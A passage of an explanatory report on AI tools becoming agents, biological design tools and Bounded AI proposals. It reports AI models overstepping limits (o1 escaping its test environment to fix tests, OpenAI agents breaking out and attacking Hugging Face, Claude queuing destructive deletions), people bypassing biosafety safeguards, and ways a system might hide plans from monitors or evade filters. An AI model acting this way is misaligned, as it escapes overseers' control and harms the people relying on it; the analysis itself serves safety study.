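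### Genomes that worked

Unlike the drug-discovery team and Wittmann's group, Samuel King, a doctoral student at Stanford University, and his colleagues built what their software designed. In September 2025 they posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which reports the first working virus genomes written by AI. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people.

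Of 302 designs, 16 proved to be working viruses, according to The Day After AI's *Stanford AI Designs 16 Functional Viruses from 302 Synthetic Genomes*. The purpose was medical, since doctors would like to use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. A mixture of the new viruses killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus the team had based its designs on. A comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do this, according to a summary by CAS, a scientific information service.

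The experiment shows that AI models can design a complete, working bacteriophage, as well as describe living things. It doesn't show that anyone could design a virus that infects people. Bacteriophage genomes are very small, and CAS points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing them. Evo 2's developers had also left certain viral sequences out of its training data. Most of the 302 designs failed, and identifying the ones that worked required skilled people and a good laboratory.

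### How many tools raise concern

The tools in these three cases are a tiny part of the field. RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that published Smith and colleagues' paper, tried to find out how many others deserve attention. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They chose 57 of the most advanced and rated each on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. They rated 13 "Red", meaning someone should act on them, and 15 "Amber", meaning they deserve a closer look. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

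At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) were open source, so their developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The 23% rated Red is a share of the 57 most advanced tools, not an estimate for all 1,131, most of which are probably less capable.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It reports documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them, and more than half of those were general-purpose language models from the leading companies.

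| Finding by Epoch AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Leading language models with safeguards | 95% |
| Other models with safeguards | 1.4% |
| All models with a documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| All models with downloadable weights | 23% |
| All models with public code for running them | 58% |

The gap between 95% and 1.4% is less alarming than it looks, because the second figure includes many models that nobody could use to hurt anyone, and these need no safeguards. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards. Its staff checked every reported one by hand, but language models did most of the reading. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work. It leaves their details out of its public database and gives them only to people with a legitimate interest, since a list of unprotected models could itself be used for harm as well as good.

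The companies that make general-purpose systems expect misuse and test for it before release. Universities build most of the biological models, and few document any such test. This difference matters when judging whether narrow systems are safer. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policies.

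### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

A design matters only if someone can make it, and so far there is little evidence that AI helps beginners do this. Frosst and Hooker (2024) reviewed research on both chatbots and biological tools, found much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk at the time. An earlier RAND report found that the language models of its day did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* warns that written tests can show that a model knows a great deal about biology without showing that an amateur could use that knowledge.

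*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to put beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no experience of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in virology research. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them access to language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

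Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The difference is too small to be meaningful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with the models came to think less of them, while people without them increasingly believed the models would have helped.

Other results favoured the models. The group that used them had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, the clearest case, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further through the intermediate steps. From all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the models probably helped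 a little, and the data are evidence against a very large effect. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the planned one proved uninformative, which makes it weaker evidence.

The planned analysis was uninformative because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence. If language models really doubled the odds of completing it, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time.

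### Later models and skilled users

The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped beginners. GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks of the trial, and companies have since released several more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what would happen if developers connected models to specialised software and automated laboratories.

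Skilled users may benefit more than beginners did. The models often got exact details wrong, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An experienced biologist would be better at both, just as the dermatologists were able to reject unsupported advice from CORA. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other AI systems have sped up trained researchers' work. Some evidence suggests that skilled people try to get around the limits on AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on working scientists who had bypassed the company's biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

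The trial also tested chatbots, while the surveys cover mostly design tools. A better design is of little use to someone who can't complete basic laboratory work, but it may be what a skilled person lacks. Hong and colleagues' result therefore gives some reassurance about beginners but very little about the main users of narrow tools. In one respect it may overstate what beginners can do, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

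General-purpose AI agents might also help beginners run the tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, considers whether such agents could reduce the expertise that biological tools require. It sets aside many tools for classification and quality control because they add little to the risk. Zakaria warns that a tool isn't safe just because it is hard to use, since connecting it to a general-purpose system can remove much of the difficulty.

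### Rules for the physical step

The main American rules of 2026 apply when someone turns a design into something physical. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts certain dangerous research, including attempts to make organisms designed on a computer. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as building design software, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part.

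*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a charity, describes a second policy, which followed on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, and the authorities will receive reports of suspicious orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It covers only federally funded buyers, so NTI wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June 2026 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had already joined DNA manufacturers in asking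 for a law.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

Concentrating on manufacture is practical because the authorities can inspect suppliers more easily than they can control software that people have already copied in dozens of countries. It also suits passive tools, whose designs hurt nobody until someone makes them. But neither American policy places duties on most developers of design tools, so protection depends heavily on how well the screening works. A RAND report of August 2026 would add safeguards before manufacture. Its nine recommendations include protecting the biological tools and datasets themselves, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding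 against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### When narrowness protects people

The molecule generator, the protein-design software and the genome models were all passive. They produced designs, and people chose the goals and decided what to build. Passivity guards against a system acting on harmful aims of its own, but it doesn't reduce misuse, because the person misusing the tool supplies the aim and carries it out. Karnofsky counted on a person to read the system's output and decide what to do, but in these cases that person is the source of the danger.

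Whether narrowness makes a tool safer depends on its domain. A chess program can attack as well as it defends, but the worst most people could do with it is cheat at chess. A model that predicts toxicity may be just as narrow, but reversing its purpose means using it to poison people. Developers can learn a lot about a narrow tool's risks by asking how it would help someone with the opposite goal.

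A narrow tool also helps with only some of the steps towards a weapon, and the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial had great difficulty with the others. The difficulty of laboratory work protects people from an incompetent attacker, but much less from someone who has already learned how to do it. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 specialised biological tools, 29 of them as needing no immediate action and 13 as Red. Because all 57 were specialised, the difference in risk must come from what the tools can do and who can get them.

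## Why tools tend to be turned into agents

In every case so far, a person has decided what to do with the tool's answer. The tool's owner can remove that person, and Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that owners will usually have good reason to. The "want" in his title refers mostly to what the owners want. He claims that a system allowed to act will be worth more to them than one that only advises, and will also become more intelligent.

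### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which comes from a four-page paper of 1967 about parallel processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a LessWrong post, gives it in general form. If nobody can speed up a fraction *f* of a job, the whole job can never run more than 1/*f* times as fast, whatever happens to the rest. When the rest runs *s* times as fast, the whole job runs

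1 / ( *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* )

times as fast.

Branwen applies the law to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the firm's trading speed. He thinks no firm in this business can stay profitable with many human checks. That makes it hard for staff to find a fault and step in before losses mount, and he gives the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

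The benefit of removing the person also grows as the tool improves. Suppose a slower trader takes two seconds per decision, one for the program and one for the person. Removing the person would double the speed. If the program then becomes ten times as fast, a decision takes 1.1 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the person, and removing the person would make trading 11 times as fast. At some point, Branwen says, the gain could justify a replacement that is worse than the person in many other ways.

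Accuracy can also be a reason to let a tool act on its own. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings. Medicine may be at a similar stage for some written cases, since doctors with access to a language model have scored below the model alone.

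Most people also want advice because it helps them achieve something. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author said in a 2019 talk that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The new training rewarded the system for steering users, which consequence-invariant training rules out. The switch didn't remove a human check, since nobody had been approving recommendations one by one.

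### Choosing what to learn

Branwen's less familiar argument is about intelligence. A purely passive system learns from whatever data people give it and treats every question alike. He argues that a system that can choose will learn more and compute better, and he identifies such choices at several levels.

| Level | What the system can choose |
|---|---|
| A single computation | Which parts of the input to examine, how long to continue, what to look up in memory |
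| Training | Which examples to study next, how much to adjust the network |
| Data | Which new examples to ask for |
| Design | The size and structure of the network |
| The outside world | Which experiments or moves to try |

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, and each test shows only whether one dose is safe. With doses picked at random, it takes about 2,000 tests on average to narrow the answer to a thousandth of the original range. If the chemist always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this kind for a toy problem, in which a learner that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), instead of 1/ε, to reach an error of ε.

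A system that chooses its own actions can also fill gaps in its training data. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which led to positions that weren't in the records. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain very poor strategies, because no competent player had used them.

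But most of these choices don't require any power over the world. A network that processes the blurred part of a photograph twice is still passive, because it only gives an answer. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program can serve as an adviser. Only the last row of the table requires action in the outside world, and people can do those experiments themselves, as biologists did when they tested the AI-written virus genomes. Passive training can also teach a model a lot, since today's language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text.

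Branwen would answer that an algorithm and its environment are separated by many layers rather than a sharp boundary, and that a system can do more with each layer it controls. On this view, keeping a system away from the outermost layer always makes it somewhat less capable, but the size of the loss doesn't follow from the argument. He also admits that the extra choices make systems harder to build and can require much more computation, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

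*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. One example is o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is right, a company that trains a model on ever harder problems may not be able to make it more capable without also making it take more initiative.

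### The proof that agents include tools

Branwen also offers a short proof. An agent can choose to give an answer and do nothing else, so anything a tool can do, an agent can do too. Let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and U(π) how well policy π performs. Then

max over π in *A* of U(π) ≥ max over π in *T* of U(π).

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policy in each set, which training may not find. Branwen says that to match the tool in practice, an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must operate long enough for the benefits of trying things out to outweigh the losses.

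A shop's chatbot shows how the second condition can fail. Suppose letting it issue refunds would earn the shop an extra $1 per question once it had learned which customers to refund. If it makes 200 wrong refunds of $30 while learning, the shop loses $6,000 and needs another 6,000 questions to recover the money. At 500 questions a year, that would take 12 years. Where a mistake can kill someone, learning by trial may never be worth the harm.

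The proof also assumes that U measures what people want. Developers select policies with a proxy, and a larger set contains more policies that the proxy overrates. As with the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier example, an agent selected from *A* could score higher than any tool but do worse work. The inequality also does not address safety unless U counts harm to other people.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

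Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI could recommend turning itself into an agent. When someone asks a tool for the best plan within his money, energy and influence, the plan can also use the AI itself as a resource. For almost any goal, according to Armstrong, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable. This step may not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the tool's software into another design, or getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its recommendations.

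Whether a search finds such a plan depends on what it searches. A route planner compares roads, so no route it finds can include a change to the route planner. A planner as general as Karnofsky's would also have to consider software. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Another replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. A defender of the argument granted that it was certain only in a toy set-up, and that the real question was how far it applied outside one.

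Somebody still has to accept the plan, but people may agree to it in small steps. A commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. Karnofsky's own scheme allowed for this in data collection.

### Where a tool stops being a tool

The same discussion shows how hard it is to say when a tool has become an agent. Commenters agreed fairly easily that a calculator is a tool and a cat is an agent, but they had more trouble with robot vacuum cleaners, thermostats that respond to people in the room, and trading programs. One wrote that the concepts are clear at the extremes but "tend to get muddled in the middle".

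A rule against agents would be similarly unclear, and a company could comply with it while defeating its purpose. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every action. The company could hire a clerk to approve 3,000 actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than ten seconds for each. If the law instead forbids software that carries out its own plans, one company could legally sell a planner that only prints commands, and another could legally sell a short program that runs them.

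Approval can become a formality even when nobody is trying to evade a rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people using the company's programming agent approved 97% of its permission requests, and in August Anthropic began replacing those requests with an automated check on most subscription plans.

### A loop around the model

The short program that runs the planner's commands is a simple scaffold that, unlike the one in the Scientist AI design, carries out the model's answers. It typically works as follows.

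1. Write the goal and a list of available commands into the model's input.
2. Ask the model what to do next.
3. If the answer contains one of the commands, run it.
4. Add the result to the input.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the model reports that it has finished or the code has reached a set limit.

Suppose the goal is to free space on a full disk. The model outputs a command that lists the largest files, and the scaffold runs it and adds the list to the model's input. The model then outputs a command that deletes one of the files, and the scaffold runs that too. The model still only receives and returns text, as it did when it was a tool, and nobody has retrained it. The scaffold supplies the last line of Karnofsky's agent program, which executes the chosen action.

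A test of the model alone can therefore show that the model is passive without showing what the finished product does. The same would be true of Scientist AI's Predictor if developers used it inside an agent.

Scaffolds are easy to write but work well only with a reliable model. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, and one error ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.8% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so they may do better. The two models would look almost equally good to someone asking single questions. A developer who sets out only to improve a tool's answers may therefore turn a poor agent into a useful one.

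For this reason, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that language models that plan well would accelerate later agents. One response is to restrict agents and promote tools. The post raises the opposite possibility of speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that influential agents arrive before people have built up too much planning ability for them to use. This makes sense only if nobody can stop people from building agents.

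### Many services, one general system

An owner can also turn tools into an agent by joining them together. Drexler hoped that many bounded services would make a general agent unnecessary. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, warns of danger in a similar arrangement. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of less capable agents that have general intelligence only as a group.

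Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and has agent B find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results.

Tomašev and colleagues expect companies to build networks of specialized agents, because a specialist that is good enough costs less than a leading general model. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets models connect to outside tools and data, make it easier to link the specialists. General ability could grow gradually as companies add agents to the network, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. The researchers would still count the network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI even if it included people, provided that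 the network set the goals and hired them for narrow jobs, such as physical work.

Limiting each part of a system does not limit the system as a whole. For example, a purchasing service might be limited to spending $100 and running for one minute per call. A program that calls it 10,000 times in a row could still spend $1 million in about a week without any call exceeding those limits. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form.

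The patchwork idea has so far been argued for but not demonstrated. The financial report shows four programs doing one job that a single model with search and a code interpreter could also do. By Tomašev and colleagues' own standard, a network must routinely solve problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and watching for clusters of agents that stay closely connected. They also say that the network will remain sparse while agents are costly to deploy. In a Deloitte survey reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% of 501 business leaders said their companies used several coordinated agents at scale.

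The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes that concerns about agents are important. The post accepts that tools may be key components of a safe AGI, but adds that anyone able to build one could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent.

### What companies had done by late 2026

Branwen predicted that people would systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of this prediction. It reports a survey of 1,719 people, carried out for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June, and defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The share of companies using agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose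 from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

Chatbots were still much more common. About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the business, compared with about 20% for agents. Agent use also varied by department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. These figures support Branwen's view that demand for agents would grow, but they don't show that agents are replacing tools.

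A later survey, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (December 2026), covers 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that already used agents. Agents could make or approve important business decisions in 41% of these organisations, start financial transactions in 21%, and sign and execute contracts in 19%. In the past year, 99% of the organisations had dealt with at least one problem or near miss, but EY did not measure severity and counted errors that someone had blocked in time.

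An agent can cause some accidents that a tool could not cause alone. Anthropic reports that in one session at the company, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A tool would have printed the same commands, which would have had no effect until a person ran them.

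Records of use show people handing over control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. These figures come from one company's product, and programmers can usually undo a mistake more easily than a surgeon or a bank can.

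Other data from the same company do not show a steady move away from collaboration. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 57% of the use Anthropic studied was collaborative and that the AI performed the task directly in the other 43%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the collaborative share had risen slightly since November 2025, both in the company's chat product and among businesses using its models through their own software.

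### Where tools persist

Amdahl's law helps explain where people will keep using tools, because removing the human step saves little time when most of the delay comes from other steps. Suppose testing a new drug takes eight years and a committee spends a month deciding whether to approve it. Replacing the committee with a program that decides instantly would make the process only about 1% faster. By contrast, the trading firm in Branwen's example could double its speed by removing the human step. Tools should therefore last longest where the physical work is slow and mistakes have serious consequences, as in much of medicine, construction and laboratory science.

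Many buyers also want to keep control. In a November 2026 study of large American companies by PYMNTS, a business research company, 89% said they used agentic AI. Yet 78% would let agents do no more than read company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, even with approval. PYMNTS doesn't explain in its summary how it chose the companies, but the figures suggest that many systems sold as agents still work as tools. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,667 executives, of whom 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI.

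Owners can also choose something between a system that only gives advice and one that acts freely. A trading firm can let a program trade without a person approving each order, and still limit the size of an order and the loss in a day. The program is then a bounded agent, and it trades at full speed. Branwen's economic argument explains why owners stop requiring approval for each action, but it does not show that they have to remove the limits as well.

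### Changing the incentive

Branwen says regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain. The law can change that pressure by changing who pays for an accident. Suppose a company saves $200,000 a year by removing a human reviewer, and this raises the yearly chance of a $50 million accident by one percentage point. The expected damage rises by $500,000 a year, more than the saving. But a company worth only $5 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss rises by only $50,000 a year, and it still profits from removing the reviewer. If the law made the company insure against the full damage, removing the reviewer would lose it money, as long as the insurer could estimate the risk. Aguirre's proposed rules also aim to change what developers gain by building agents.

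Such a law works best where every competitor has to obey it. A trading firm that keeps its human reviewers will lose business to a foreign rival that doesn't, unless the rival's government has a similar rule or regulators keep the rival out of the market. Armed forces face the same problem and have no common regulator. Branwen writes that the US Air Force has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he expects competition with Russia and China to push the Pentagon towards drones that need no pilot.

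## How an AI system's abilities can be limited, and where the limits fail

A trading firm can let a program trade without approval and still cap the day's losses. In the 2025 post *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz proposes a similar arrangement for powerful AI in general. He wrote it at Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with AI risk. The proposal is meant for a world where AI development has not slowed and no one has learned in time how to make very powerful systems good for people.

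Mateusz starts from the view of Adam Shimi, another writer on AI safety, that the danger lies in effects that have no known limit and that nobody can interrupt. If so, people could avoid the danger by building systems that have limited effects and can be stopped. A Bounded AI may act on its own and have large effects, but those effects have to stay inside a chosen domain and obey constraints there. The limits should hold even if the system works against its operators.

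Karnofsky left out the step that carries out the program's chosen action, whereas Mateusz keeps it but restricts what it can reach. The owner therefore still gets much of the benefit of an agent. Mateusz admits that some pressure to build less restricted agents would remain, and he expects wide adoption only if someone shows that bounded systems are capable and safe.

### Between useful and dangerous

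Mateusz pictures each AI ability as one dimension of a large space. Some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe. He calls the region between these thresholds the Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities. Systems in this zone have "spiked" profiles, with great ability in a few areas and little in others. The proposal depends on the conjecture that such systems can safely provide the main benefits of superintelligence.

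In a simplified example, a system's skill at chemistry, *x*, and its skill at manipulating people, *y*, are each scored from 0 to 10. The system is useful when *x* is at least 7 and dangerous when *x* + *y* is at least 12. A system with *x* = 8 and *y* = 2 is therefore both useful and safe.

But training might never produce skill at chemistry without general intelligence. If *y* is always at least *x* − 1, any useful system has a total of at least 7 + 6 = 13, so the zone is empty. If *y* can be up to three points below *x*, the zone runs only from *x* = 7 to just under 7.5.

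Mateusz leaves open whether the real zone exists, how large it is and how to measure it. The evidence from human minds is mixed. General intelligence seems to support many different abilities, yet dyslexia and dyscalculia each impair one skill and leave general intelligence intact. A commenter on the post thought it would be hard, with present knowledge, to build a system that reasons very well in one domain but can't reason about taking over the world. A system could also start inside the zone and leave it later because it learns more, people modify it, or its surroundings change.

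### Four questions about a system's effects

To decide whether a system is bounded, Mateusz asks how large its effects can be and whether people can interrupt them. He asks both questions about effects inside the domain and effects outside it. The four answers make up the system's specification. The system counts as a Bounded AI only if that specification is enough to infer that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. For a system that runs drug experiments in one laboratory, the answers might look like this:

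| | How large can the effects be? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | A failed reaction could destroy the equipment on one bench | Staff can cut the power within a minute |
| Outside the laboratory | No sample leaves without a signed release | Staff can recall a sample, but not a molecule's design once it is public |

Mateusz wants stricter limits outside the domain, where people usually have less control. Effects inside the domain should not be able to spread beyond it. In the table, the published design breaks this rule, as did the plans for the home fusion reactor.

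The specification describes the whole system, which may include several models, a scaffold, filters and human checks. A scaffold can give a model new abilities, while monitoring can take others away. Limits that developers add after training work only if the model can't get around them. For example, a filter that blocks outgoing messages containing chemical formulas will fail if the model can invent a code for them. A more capable model may therefore need a different limit, even if its job hasn't changed.

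### Stopping a system in time

Interruptibility is the ability of people to notice a system's harmful effects and stop them in time. It depends on three durations:

time to notice + time to stop < time until the damage is unacceptable.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent can spend $1,000 a minute. Staff check the accounts every half hour and need five minutes to shut the agent down, so it can waste at most $35,000. If the company can bear a loss of $50,000, the agent is interruptible. A new version that works ten times as fast could waste $350,000 before anyone stopped it, even if staff monitored it just as carefully. A $50,000 limit on the agent's bank account would cap the loss at either speed.

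Mateusz expects limits on a system to make it easier to interrupt. He treats interruption as a second layer of protection when people are unsure whether the system's abilities are below the dangerous threshold. This depends on harmful effects becoming noticeable before they become unacceptable. A commenter asked how this differed from corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. The reply was that bounded systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility.

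An incident in July 2026 shows how the assumption can fail. Two OpenAI models escaped a contained environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Christiano (2026) adds in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the agents eventually took over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation.

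The incident counts against relying on a sealed environment alone, since the seal failed against models that were good at breaking into computers, and the owner took a week to connect the damage with its own system. It doesn't refute Bounded AI, because these were general models under test and nobody had limited their abilities in the way Mateusz proposes. Mateusz also lists ways a very capable system might hide its plans from people who monitor it, such as reasoning in its internal numbers instead of in words, or concealing messages in ordinary-looking text.

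### A laboratory assistant

Mateusz works through four examples. The most detailed is an assistant that looks for new drugs and tests them without a person running each step.

| Part of the specification | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Domain | Searching the literature and the internet, planning computer searches for drugs, testing candidates in glassware or on organoids (small laboratory-grown tissues that resemble organs) |
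| Risks | A reaction that damages equipment, or a drug with disastrous effects that nobody foresaw |
| Required abilities | Understanding papers, using search tools, describing sets of molecules to search, running experiments and correcting faults |
| Forbidden abilities | Good models of human psychology and social dynamics, and computer engineering that would let the assistant copy itself or escape |
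| Safety measures | Outside approval of every experiment, a search biased towards drugs like those already tested, tests on simulated organs, and full trials on animals and people |

The approval can come from a person or from an automated check that doesn't use AI. By Amdahl's law, a human check delays the research very little if the review takes an hour and the experiment takes a week. Biasing the search towards familiar drugs works much like Taylor's quantilizer, which picks from plans that people already consider fairly safe. Both methods can miss the best option, since the best treatment for a disease may be unlike anything that chemists have tested.

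A laboratory can withhold the means of escape from an AI assistant more reliably than it can remove the assistant's ability to attack software. It can keep the assistant off the live internet, give it a stored copy of the scientific literature, and lock the computers that hold the model. Removing the ability would be difficult because the assistant needs some programming skill to plan searches and control instruments, and an assistant that can fix faults in laboratory software already has part of what it needs to attack other software.

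Skill at persuasion presents a similar difficulty. Mateusz points out that a model for drug research doesn't have to learn about politics or society, which is true if it learns only from molecular structures. But his assistant has to read papers, and developers usually teach a model to read English well by training it on vast amounts of human writing. Models trained that way have out-argued champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

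Mateusz mentions an odd workaround, though not as a serious plan. Developers would translate a scientific library into Sumerian, a long-dead language, and train the scientist AI on nothing else. A weaker model would translate its answers into English, but only if they concerned medical research. The scientist AI could then manipulate people only by first tricking the translator, and any Sumerian online would be a sign that it had escaped. The scheme limits whom the system can talk to, which is easier than limiting what it understands. It would not prevent the system from describing a poison as a medical finding.

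The list of forbidden abilities does not include designing poisons. The assistant could hardly do without this ability, because it needs the same kind of toxicity predictions that Urbina's team used to design toxic molecules. Only the checks on what the assistant makes and publishes can limit this risk.

Two of the other examples show the same contrast. Mateusz would deny a programming agent the ability to introduce security flaws deliberately, but a programmer who knows how to avoid a flaw usually knows how to create one. He would also keep an AI surgeon from understanding its practice simulator well enough to cheat. This limit looks more achievable, since a surgeon needs to know anatomy but not the simulator's code.

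### Domains where helping and harming take the same skill

Mateusz calls a domain *high-risk* if the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. His examples include self-driving cars, software that lives depend on, medical research and psychotherapy. In psychotherapy, for example, a program that understands a patient well enough to relieve his fears could also exploit those fears.

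A system with little power to do damage poses no threat of catastrophe, and few people would knowingly deploy one that could only do damage. Mateusz worries about systems that are capable of both great benefit and great damage, because the benefits encourage optimism about the risks. Companies then work to prevent the accidents they expect within their planning period and neglect rarer, larger ones.

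For example, minor collisions might cost the owner of a fleet of self-driving cars $1 million a year, while each year there is a 2% chance of a software fault that causes $1 billion of damage. The fault costs $20 million a year on average, 20 times as much as the collisions. But there is a 90% chance that the fault won't happen in a five-year period, and until it happens, an owner who learns only from experience will spend the safety budget on collisions.

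Mateusz rules out domains where a great deal could go wrong and people still understand very little, such as the automation of AI alignment research. Designers can bound a system's effects only if they know the domain well enough to say which effects are dangerous. An AI system doing this research might propose a training method that makes models appear obedient without making them so. Its overseers could approve the method because they lacked a good test, and developers could use it on every system they built afterwards, which would spread the effects beyond the domain.

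Mateusz would still allow a bounded system to do parts of the work that people can reliably check. It might be allowed to run a test that researchers have already specified, but not to judge whether the test is good. The exclusion may be hard to maintain, since Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

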